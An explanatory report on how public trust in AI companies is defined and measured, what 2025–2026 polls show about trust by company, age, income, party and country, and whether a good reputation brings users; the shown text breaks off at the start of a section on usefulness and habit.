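# Public trust in AI companies and whether reputation affects the use of their products

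## What trust, reputation and adoption mean, and how they are measured

Most Americans say they distrust artificial intelligence (AI), and few think the people who run AI companies are trustworthy. Even so, the share of Americans who use AI has grown.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses surveys by the polling company Morning Consult to document low trust in AI and growing use of chatbots (programs that answer questions in ordinary conversation). In May 2026, 63% of US adults said they trusted AI only a little or not at all, and 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. The share who said they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users, ahead of Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers also compete for public approval through safety commitments,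 political positions and advertising. It is hard to tell whether approval brings them users, partly because pollsters and scholars use "trust" to mean several different things.

### Trust in AI, in an answer and in a company

Trust in a chatbot's answers is a judgment about whether they are correct, while trust in AI is a broader attitude toward the technology, whoever supplies it. Trust in a company is the willingness to rely on it, based on beliefs about its competence, good will and honesty. Someone may believe a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule but object to what its maker does with the conversation, or admire the maker but check every figure. *In companies we trust* (Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) argued that trust in the company deserves separate study. Many customers have dealt with a company for years but have little experience of AI, so the appeal of an AI service may depend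 on who offers it.

Their definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, and a person who is willing may still not take it.

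Mayer and colleagues argued that trust comes from believing that another party has ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so people may trust a colleague with technical analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person trusting, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. A company that pursued profit at all costs would be consistent, but people who reject that principle would not see it as having integrity.

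For an AI company, ability covers whether the chatbot works. Perceived social goodness, the belief that a company acts for the good of society whatever the quality of its product, belongs with benevolence and integrity. The fit is not exact, because Mayer and colleagues wrote about two parties inside an organization, and by benevolence they meant something like a mentor's care for a protégé. A company could treat its customers generously while harming illustrators or the neighbors of its data centers. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) applies the three beliefs to AI developers and widens benevolence to mean that a company considers what its technology will do to society and listens to its customers. People can think a company benevolent in this sense without expecting any favor from it, so it is less obvious why they would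 prefer its product.

Mayer and colleagues stressed that people can also cooperate with a party they do not trust. They do so when someone else would punish a betrayal, when they have nothing important at stake, when the other party's own interests lead it to behave as they want, or when they have no alternative. Asking a chatbot for a dinner recipe risks very little, so it is poor evidence that a person trusts the company behind the chatbot.

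### Reputation and reputation management

Trust is one person's attitude, while reputation is a judgment of a company that is widely shared among the public. *Can We Adequately Assess Corporate Reputation?* (Bundy, Deephouse and colleagues, 2022) points out that a reputation is always *for* something and *according to* someone. One person admires Apple for its products, and another thinks poorly of its human rights record. The paper shows how a single score can hide such differences by rating three imaginary companies from 0 to 10 on five qualities. One company scored 10 for both its products and its supply chain and no more than 2 for anything else, for a total of 25. Another scored 0 for both products and supply chain but between 7 and 10 for treatment of employees, social responsibility and investment return, for a total of 26.

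Commercial reputation rankings have the same weakness. For the ranking that Axios (2026) publishes, the Harris Poll asked 6,226 Americans to name the companies with the best and worst reputations. It then had 18,523 people each rate three companies they already knew from the 100 named most often. In 2026 Harris removed "Values" and "Good Causes", along with growth and innovation, from the qualities that make up the score, and added relevance. Companies' overall scores differed from those under the old model by an average of 0.1 points. Perhaps the moral questions added little because people who like a company rate it well on everything. Whatever the reason, such a score is a weak guide to whether the public thinks a company does good.

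Reputation management is anything a company does mainly to improve its reputation, from advertising to public commitments. An image campaign is the part of this work that uses paid or planned communication to convey the company's character rather than what its products do. Large firms treat reputation management as ordinary business, and the telecoms group Telefónica reports reputation scores to its board. In practice, outsiders can rarely tell whether reputation was the main motive for an action. A company may refuse a contract out of conviction, for example, and also gain admirers by refusing.

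### From hearing of a product to paying for it

Adoption means starting to use a product. It falls in the middle of a series of stages: awareness (having heard of the product), consideration (being open to using it), trial, continued use and payment. Market researchers measure most of these stages separately. YouGov, a polling company, surveys consumers daily for its BrandIndex service and reports separate figures for awareness, consideration, purchase intent, current customers and former customers.

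Awareness of an AI company and use of its products often differ. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) found that 47% of US registered voters had heard of Anthropic in March 2026. Guessing probably did not inflate this figure, since only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented to catch careless answers. A month earlier, 6% of US adults said they had ever used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). This comparison is rough because people may know a company but not its product, but Pink, in *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting*, reported a similar gap for Claude alone. Over four months in 2026, awareness of Claude rose by 13 percentage points and active use rose by 4.

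Measures of use need to separate daily users from less frequent ones. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and another quarter use them several times a week or less, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People may also start using a product without first considering it, as when an employee's firm installs Copilot. A good reputation might therefore lead people to consider a company's product without helping to keep them as subscribers, or the reverse.

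### Polls, trackers and "don't know"

An opinion poll records what a sample of people say on one occasion. A daily brand tracker asks the same question continuously, so the research company can see when opinion changes. For *Most Trusted Brands 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked how much people trust each of more than 3,200 brands "to do what is right", and collected an average of over 10,000 responses per brand. Dawn Dish Soap ranked first. Its customers were presumably thinking more about how well it cleans than about ethics, and the question does not distinguish the two.

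Morning Consult summarizes the answers as net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. It adds the shares answering "a lot" and "some", then subtracts the shares answering "not much" and "not at all", so scores can range from −100 to +100 (Cartwright, 2025, *Most Trusted Brands 2025*). People who answer "don't know" count for neither side but stay in the total, which matters a great deal for young companies. Laughlin reports that 73% of US adults had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April 2026.

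An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a pollster asks 100 adults about a small AI company and a famous one.

| | Small company | Famous company |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it | 12 | 45 |
| Distrust it | 8 | 37 |
| Know the name, no opinion | 20 | 18 |
| Have never heard of it | 60 | 0 |
| Net trust, all adults | +4 | +8 |
| Net trust, only those who know the name | +10 | +8 |
| Net trust, only those with an opinion | +20 | +10 |

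The famous company has higher net trust among all adults, but the small one has higher net trust among people who have heard of each company. Of the 40 people who know the small company, 12 trust it and 8 distrust it, so its net trust among them is 30% minus 20%, or +10 points. If publicity doubled the number who had heard of it, and the newcomers divided exactly as the first 40 did, its net trust among all adults would double from +4 to +8, although nobody who already knew the company had changed their mind. A rise in net trust after a burst of news can therefore come entirely from more people having heard of the company.

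Surveys differ in whether they count people who have not heard of a brand. The Reuters Institute leaves them out when it measures trust in a news outlet, according to its *How we ask about trust in news brands* (2023). Morning Consult counts everyone for net trust but adjusts for awareness when it compares distrust across industries. The choice greatly changes some results. In spring 2026, about 11% of all US adults distrusted Elon Musk's company xAI, compared with 37% of those who were aware of it. Small gaps can be unreliable under either method. With a sample of around 2,000, the Reuters Institute normally requires a gap of about three percentage points before it calls one brand more trusted than another.

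### Experiments and stated prices

Polls can show that trust and use go together without showing that one causes the other. Frank and colleagues asked 503 Danish adults how far they trusted companies they had recently used, and how likely they were to start using an imagined AI service from each. People who trusted a company more were also more willing to use its service. But a satisfied customer might report both out of habit or because the company's app is convenient.

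A randomized experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. If researchers show one group a flattering account of a company and another a critical one, other differences between the groups tend to even out, so a difference in their answers is evidence of the account's effect. Prissé and colleagues varied five characteristics of an AI company at once, with three versions of each, to estimate how much each characteristic added to trust. This made 243 possible descriptions, of which each participant judged 40. The first 13 were practice, though participants weren't told so. The companies were fictional, and participants did not have to act on their opinions.

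A choice experiment brings in competing products and price. Participants choose several times between products whose features vary at random, usually with the option of taking none. From the choices, researchers estimate the utility, a number for how much appeal each feature or price adds. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price they would pay, and Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, give the usual rule for finding it. It is the highest price *p* at which

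*u*(product without its price) + *u*(*p*) ≥ *u*(buying nothing).

Researchers can use the same logic to put a dollar value on one feature. If, for one person, an outside safety audit adds 0.6 units of utility to a chatbot and each extra dollar a month removes 0.05, the audit is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = $12 a month to that person. Researchers can then compare the dollar value of a moral feature with that of speed or accuracy.

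These dollar amounts are usually hypothetical. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, and a revealed preference is what their actual choices show. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. To measure it, economists need a method that gives people a reason to answer truthfully. In one such method, a participant states the most they would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. The participant must buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than the stated maximum. Since the stated maximum never sets the price, exaggerating it can only lead the participant to buy at a price above what the item is worth to them.

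Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that compared hypothetical with real payments and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by 21% on average. At that rate, someone who says they would pay $20 a month would actually pay about $16.50. Choice experiments overstated willingness to pay by about ten percentage points more than asking for a price outright, although many marketing scholars had expected them to be more accurate because they resemble shopping. For specialty goods, which buyers make a particular effort to find, the predicted overstatement was 28% with direct questions and 40% with indirect methods such as choice experiments. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 87 valuation studies, reports a larger overstatement, by a factor of two.

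A chatbot subscription is an ordinary consumer good, like the products Schmidt and Bijmolt studied. But choosing a responsible company also benefits society, and buyers share that benefit with everyone and may enjoy claiming to care about it. If people overstate what they would pay by the same proportion for every product, a comparison between two companies still ranks them correctly. If they overstate the value of the moral feature more than that of the practical ones, a choice experiment will make responsible behavior look more profitable than it is.

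### Records of what people do

Two kinds of commercial data come closer to showing people's preferences through their behavior. Analytics firms estimate app downloads from store rankings and samples of phones. Other firms compile anonymized card payments from a sample of consumers, which show who subscribes, renews and cancels. Download estimates indicate how many people try an app, but they miss people who use a chatbot in a browser or through an employer's system. Card data omit corporate contracts, and a subscription bought through Apple's store may appear only as a payment to Apple. Neither source records people's reasons for downloading, subscribing or canceling.

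Researchers connect such data with reputation through event studies, which compare outcomes before and after an event. Morning Consult's *How Tylenol's Trust Survived a National Controversy* (2026) is a simple example. After a public challenge to the painkiller's safety in late 2025, the share of consumers who saw negative news about it rose to five times its previous peak, but its net trust barely changed. Trust in a young AI company may be less stable because consumers haven't had decades to become familiar with it.

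A stronger design also tracks a comparison company that the event did not affect, and subtracts its change from the change at the company being studied. Such a company is hard to find among chatbots. If a scandal moves 100,000 people from ChatGPT to Claude, subtracting ChatGPT's change from Claude's gives an effect of 200,000, twice Claude's true gain.

The other danger is a confound, something else that happened at the same time and could explain the change. Laughlin found that average net trust in ten AI brands peaked near 12 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The fall coincided with layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes, and the tracking data cannot separate their effects. The same problem affects the two episodes of early 2026 that seem most likely to show reputation affecting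 use, Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign and its dispute with the Pentagon. They happened so close together that either could explain a rise in Claude's use that spring, as could any improvement in Claude itself.

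## What the public thinks of AI companies

Americans distrust AI companies, but they distrust most other large institutions too. On May 6, 2026, Morning Consult gave 1,048 US adults a list of 16 kinds of people and institutions and asked which they trusted to use AI responsibly. Laughlin reports that AI companies had a net trust of −14. Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5). Banks (−7) and retailers (−11) scored higher than AI companies, while large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and the federal government (−28) scored lower.

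Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and blamed decades of skepticism toward big institutions, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Morning Consult's scores partly support him, but AI also compares badly with ordinary consumer goods. It has the tenth-highest distrust of the 198 categories in which Morning Consult tracks at least four brands. On average, though, only 25.5% of the people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 32.2% for tobacco, 25.8% for hard seltzers (alcoholic sparkling water) and 25.4% for social media.

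Respondents to the May survey also said whether they agreed with 16 favorable and 16 unfavorable statements about US AI companies. The favorable statements with the most support concerned usefulness, with 31% agreeing that the companies make information easier to access and 30% that they help to advance medical and scientific research. The favorable statements with the least support concerned character. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harms of their products, and 12% that their leaders are credible and trustworthy, the lowest share for any statement. The public therefore rates the companies' ability above their benevolence and integrity, but rates none of the three very highly.

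The 12% figure is easy to misread because people who did not agree with a statement did not necessarily believe the opposite. On the same list, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Similarly, 31% agreed that the companies put profit before the public good and 15% that they help to solve important societal problems, so at least 54% agreed with neither.

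Other pollsters also found low trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24% had some or a lot. Only 3% chose "a lot", while 45% chose "none at all". In December, Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026) used Pew Research Center data to report that few Americans have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, which is close to a measure of perceived social goodness. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), conducted with Bentley University, found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

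Anthropic, itself an AI company, found a still lower figure (Anthropic, 2026). It surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI. Anthropic has an interest in this result. Low trust reflects badly on it as a member of the industry, but also supports its proposals for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems, which it mentions alongside the results.

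Opinion of the technology itself is also gloomy. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted between June 22 and 28, 2026. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought AI was developing too fast. People can have either worry without blaming a particular company.

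### Why the polls disagree

The share of respondents expressing trust ranges from 12% to more than 30% across the surveys. Chance can't explain a gap this large, since Anthropic's survey has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points and sampling error in the others is at most a few points. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the pollsters asked.

Polls on trust in AI companies ask about different things, and their results differ. In March and April 2026, net trust in the leading AI brands averaged +11.7, according to Laughlin's breakdown by audience. A few days later, the same polling company found net trust of −14 for "AI companies". People probably think of an app they find useful when asked about a brand, and of the news when asked about the industry. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, from autumn 2026, found that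 most people had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Yet Morning Consult had found net trust of +11.2 for ChatGPT there that spring. Gallup asked about "businesses" in general, which would include a supermarket that uses AI to manage its stock.

The polls also differed in what they asked people to trust institutions to do. Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly, and AI companies scored 14 points above the federal government. Anthropic asked about making decisions on how AI develops, and AI companies came last of all the institutions listed, at 15%, behind the federal government at 20% and independent experts at 43%. These results are compatible, because someone may think the government uses AI clumsily but still want elected officials, rather than the companies, to set the rules. Questions about leaders vary in the same way.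 YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from November 13, asked about the leaders of major AI companies without naming a task. A chief executive might do well on that question for being honest but badly on one about taking risks with AI.

The largest differences between polls come from how they treat people who have no view. Morning Consult offers "Don't know / No opinion" as an answer when it asks about brands, and an average of 58% of adults chose it for the leading AI brands. In the Quinnipiac survey, 98% gave an opinion on the leaders of AI companies. Some of them must have had only a vague impression, and people with a vague impression of a powerful industry are likely to answer "not so much".

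In a poll for CNBC, Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reported that 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, 71% did not trust Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 70% Elon Musk and 69% OpenAI's Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. The News International reported that more than three in four distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which would make him more widely distrusted than Altman.

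TechSpot, a technology news site, gave Altman's trust rating as 31%. This and his 69% distrust rating add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option. Many people under 35 could recognize Zuckerberg or Musk, but fewer could say who Amodei is. People can reasonably say they don't trust someone they have never heard of, so part of Amodei's score probably reflects his obscurity. Obscurity can't explain all of it, because Nadella is hardly a celebrity and ranked first for trust.

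### Comparing the companies

Morning Consult's brand data allow a fairer comparison because the company asks about every brand in the same way and lets people say they have no opinion. The table shows US adults' answers from March and April 2026, in percent. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust, all adults | Net trust, those with an opinion |
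|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38 | 15 | 47 | +23 | +43 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37 | 16 | 47 | +21 | +40 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | +9 | +16 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | +8 | +12 |
| Perplexity | 20 | 12 | 68 | +8 | +25 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | +8 | +31 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

Among all adults, OpenAI, Meta AI, Anthropic and Perplexity (an AI search company) are practically level. Among people with an opinion, Anthropic is 15 points ahead of OpenAI and 19 ahead of Meta AI, though well behind Gemini and Copilot. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore depends on excluding the 73% who have no view of Anthropic.

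Only people already familiar with a company rate it in the Axios Harris ranking, about 325 for each company. The 2026 ranking placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th among 100 companies, according to Axios. The chipmaker NVIDIA came fourth, so a company can be central to the AI industry and still have a good reputation. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) lists Anthropic with Toyota, Honda and Samsung as an example of "durable, reliable relationships", even though almost three-quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic.

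Most of Anthropic's score in the Harris ranking probably came from people who answered before its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in late February. The dates therefore don't support reading its 15th place as the public's verdict on Anthropic's refusal to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Harris published the ranking on May 19, but people nominated companies between December 15 and 22, 2025, according to Axios, and rated them from February 13 to March 3, 2026. Only the last days of rating overlapped with the height of the dispute. All the ratings came after the Super Bowl on February 8, however, so Anthropic's advertising there may have influenced some of them.

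### How little people know

The public knows the older technology companies much better than the AI specialists. When Alvarez and colleagues surveyed 2,187 registered voters between March 13 and 20, 2026, at least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. The figure was 74% for OpenAI, 54% for NVIDIA, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15% for xAI. The survey took place soon after the Pentagon dispute put Anthropic in the headlines, so its 47% presumably includes people who first heard of the company then.

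Even measures of name recognition depend on the survey method. Morning Consult's distrust figures for xAI, one for all adults and one for those aware of it, imply that about 30% of adults were aware of the company that spring. Alvarez and colleagues found half that share when they asked people to tick the names they had heard of on a list. Some people who knew Musk's chatbot Grok may not have connected it with the name xAI.

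People who have heard of Anthropic also differ from the general public. Awareness was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, about 12 points higher among men than women, and 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less. Harris weights its samples to match the US adult population, which corrects for having too many graduates among the raters, but not for the likelihood that graduates who have heard of Anthropic are keener on technology than graduates who have not.

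Many people seem to form an opinion of an AI company by using its product. According to Laughlin, people who don't use AI are about 20 percentage points more likely to answer "don't know" about any given brand, and Meta AI is the only brand on which most non-users have a view. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives were more trusting of every institution on the list, including AI companies. Nearly two-thirds of them called themselves early adopters of new technology, so their trust may have preceded their AI use.

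### Age and income

Americans' views of AI companies differ more by income than by most other characteristics. Average net trust in AI brands was 23.7 among people earning at least $100,000 a year and 7.8 among those earning less than $50,000. When asked about using AI responsibly, the higher-income group gave AI companies +11 and the lower-income group −22. Laughlin offers no explanation. Well-paid workers may have found more uses for AI in their jobs or trust companies more in general.

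Trust varies less regularly with age. Net trust in AI brands was 17.7 among millennials (roughly ages 30 to 45), 13.6 among Generation X and 9.3 among baby boomers. Generation Z, the youngest adults, had the lowest score, at 4.1. Morning Consult finds that this generation gives low scores to consumer brands of every kind, so only part of its distrust is specific to AI.

Distrust and concern about AI appear to be growing among adults under 30. Gallup found that the share of them who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first time it was a majority. Concern among older adults rose mostly between 2021 and 2023. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ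 by age* that the youngest adults are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

Young adults are wary of AI partly because of jobs. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. According to the think tank Brookings, 61% of young adults also expect AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 58% expect it to weaken their capacity for meaningful relationships. Both figures are about 20 points higher than among people over 65. Brookings argues that policy, not public relations, will determine whether this generation trusts AI. A company could hardly calm these worries by advertising its own good character, since they would apply to a chatbot from any maker.

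### The widening partisan gap

Republicans now trust AI companies more than Democrats do, and the difference is recent. In the Axios Harris ratings, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew for Meta, X, NVIDIA and TikTok. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. This is the widest gap Morning Consult has recorded.

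Axios offers several explanations for the partisan divide over AI companies. President Trump has embraced the industry, which may reassure some in his party. Democrats are more pessimistic about AI's effect on work, with 40% expecting it to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Young voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. John Gerzema, the Harris Poll's chief executive, says the public used to see the large technology companies as progressive but now thinks most AI firms have moved to the right.

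Age can explain only a small part of the gap in net trust between Democrats and Republicans, which was about 8 points in March and April. Generation Z's net trust is 13.6 points below that of millennials. If Generation Z's share of Democrats were ten percentage points larger than its share of Republicans, and the millennial share ten points smaller, the difference in age would lower the Democratic average by about 1.4 points.

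The president's influence fits the evidence better, although the gap between the parties widened recently because Democrats became less trusting, not because Republicans became more so. It seems likely that the bad news of late 2025 about layoffs, chatbots and mental health reached everyone, but that loyalty to a president who favors the industry softened its effect on Republicans. That effect seems only partial. In Gallup's figures, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group, although they remained the most trusting. Independents also don't fit a simple left-right pattern, since their net trust in AI brands was 5.9, below the Democrats' 10.9.

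Anthropic is the exception among AI companies, with a partisan gap of one point in the Harris ratings. Most of the ratings came before its quarrel with the Trump administration peaked, so they are weak evidence that the quarrel won over Democrats. The samples are also small. If each party supplied about 110 of a company's 325 raters, and individual scores typically varied by 20 points around the average, the margin of error on the gap would be about five points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but Anthropic's one-point gap could really be five or six points in favor of either party.

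In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted government involved in the development and regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), which uses July polling from closely contested congressional districts, reports that voters dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence on lawmakers. Those voters want politicians to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

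### Other countries

Distrust of AI brands is much weaker outside the rich democracies. Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries about ChatGPT. Laughlin reports that its net trust averaged 61.8 in three African countries, 51.1 in three South American ones and 50.0 in eight Asian ones. Nigeria (80.4) and India (72.5) had the highest scores. The United States scored 18.0, the United Kingdom 11.2, Australia 6.7 and Canada 3.0. These four English-speaking countries averaged 9.7, about 30 points below the rest.

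Trust was also low in several countries outside the English-speaking world, although Laughlin describes this as a problem of English-speaking countries. The Netherlands (10.0) and Sweden (10.5) scored below the United Kingdom, France (19.9) was close to the United States, and Japan (21.0) was far below its Asian neighbors. Wealth seems to matter at least as much as language. Across the 28 countries, adults under 30 had higher net trust in ChatGPT than those over 65 (38.2 to 26.6), and the gap was wider in Britain (14.8 to −6.5). In the United States, however, young adults (12.9) trusted it almost as little as the oldest (10.3).

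Expectations of AI vary by region in a similar way. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries about AI in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the results. Southeast Asians were among the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Across the 30 countries, 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data.

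Confidence in government may be part of the reason. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and an average of 54%. Mayer and colleagues, writing about trust in general, argued that people can comfortably deal with a party they know little about if they expect someone else to punish its misconduct. Singaporeans may feel more protected in this way than Americans do.

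Some of the international gap probably comes from the samples, because online surveys in poorer countries reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI notes this problem in a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG of 48,340 people in 47 countries, where the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, so the samples are unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 30 points.

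## Three answers to whether a good reputation wins users

Executives, marketing scholars and technology analysts disagree about whether a poor reputation hurts AI companies' business. Some think customers are partly buying the belief that a company is good (the goodness view). Others think people choose chatbots for their usefulness and price, or out of habit or because they are the default, and that trust mostly follows use (the usefulness view). A third group thinks reputation matters, but that a company can change it only by giving something up (the costly-signal view). Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

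### Goodness as part of the product

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expects the market to reward safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she told WIRED, in remarks excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large corporate customers. But a firm that wants a safe product may only want a chatbot that doesn't leak its files or embarrass it. That is a judgment about ability, which a buyer can make without thinking that Anthropic does any good for society.

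A better argument for the goodness view is that users can't check some of what an AI company does. They can tell whether a recipe from its assistant works, but not how the company trained its model, who reads their conversations, or whether the company will change its rules next year. Economists call such features credence qualities, because buyers must take them on trust even after using the product. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American AI users. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on those conversations. People who don't know what a company does with their data have to rely on their opinion of the company.

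Zou also ran a choice experiment in which each person chose six times between two hypothetical plans, or neither. The plans differed in price and data handling. Users valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month, one of no sponsored answers at $6.46, and one that the company would not train on their conversations at $2.97. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices. These are stated preferences, so people would probably pay less in practice.

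Such a guarantee is worth less to a buyer who doubts it. Suppose a user values fully reliable protection from human review at $11.20 a month, and is 90% sure that one company will keep its promise and 50% sure that another will. The promise is then worth about $10.08 a month from the first company and $5.60 from the second. The $4.48 difference comes entirely from how much the user trusts each company, and it would matter even to someone with no interest in ethics.

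This kind of trust concerns a company's honesty toward its own customers, which is narrower than perceived social goodness. The goodness view assumes that people infer how a company will treat them from how it treats everyone else. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, thinks this inference is natural because people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist. In *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he praised Anthropic's promise to keep advertising out of Claude and imagined a user who admits to depression and is then shown an antidepressant ad. Fast Company's *Inside the War between OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that assistants gradually learn how their users think and work. This makes leaving harder, so customers should care more about which company they commit to, as they do with banks.

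Polling shows that Americans want companies to behave responsibly. In March 2026, 2,012 US adults ranked priorities for AI in Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*. Their top three were preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data. Just Capital concluded that public support depends on companies showing that they manage the risks. But ranking priorities for companies is different from choosing an app, and people often don't choose products based on what they want from an industry.

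### The benevolent halo

A good reputation could also win users by making a company's products seem better than they are. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgments of specific qualities. Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, tested whether a company's charity improves how people judge its products. Of 44 senior managers they had asked, 86% thought it would not.

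In their first experiment, 56 participants in an executive seminar tasted the same red wine from unmarked plastic cups. Everyone read a description of the winery, and half also read that it gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. They then rated the taste from 1 to 9 and said how much they knew about wine. In the second, the researchers prompted half of 236 people recruited online to think of companies that donate out of moral conviction and the other half to think of companies that want publicity. Everyone then judged how much hair had grown between two photographs of a man's scalp. In the third, 194 people judged a tooth whitener from two pictures one shade apart. Some read about the maker's donations to the children's charity UNICEF in what they believed was either an independent news story or the company's own advertisement.

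| Product and condition | Average rating, told of the donations | Average rating, not told |
|---|---|---|
| Wine (1 to 9) | 5.07 | 4.36 |
| Hair treatment, moral motive suggested (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 4.70 |
| Hair treatment, publicity motive suggested (1 to 7) | 4.74 | 4.87 |
| Tooth whitener, news story (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 3.32 |
| Tooth whitener, company advertisement (1 to 7) | 3.36 | 3.73 |

Charity improved ratings in the wine experiment. In the others, it did so only when the motive looked generous or the news came from outside the company. The small declines in the publicity and advertisement conditions could be due to chance. In a fourth experiment, 77 executives read about a fictional software company that gave 3% of its profits to cancer research. Those who read that it gave out of conviction rated its software at 4.62 out of 7, compared with 3.53 among those who read that it wanted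 good press. The difference appeared only among people who thought it important for companies to give back to society.

The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The wine result comes from 28 people in each group and just misses statistical significance by the usual two-sided test. Nobody in the four experiments bought anything. Chernev says in Kellogg Insight's *You Can Taste the Benevolence* (2015) that people tend to buy based on such perceptions, which is likely, but the experiments did not test it.

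It is also unclear how well the halo would transfer to chatbots. Novice wine drinkers showed a large effect and self-described connoisseurs showed none, which suggests that people rely on the halo when they lack knowledge. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is like the novice, while a programmer who runs the chatbot's code all day is closer to the connoisseur. A more serious problem is that the donations had nothing to do with the products. Chernev and Blair warned that the effect might reverse when the good deed is part of the product, because customers may assume that the company sacrificed some performance for it. A commitment to AI safety is a good deed of this kind, and some users who hear of it may expect an overly cautious chatbot.

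### Usefulness, habit and defaults

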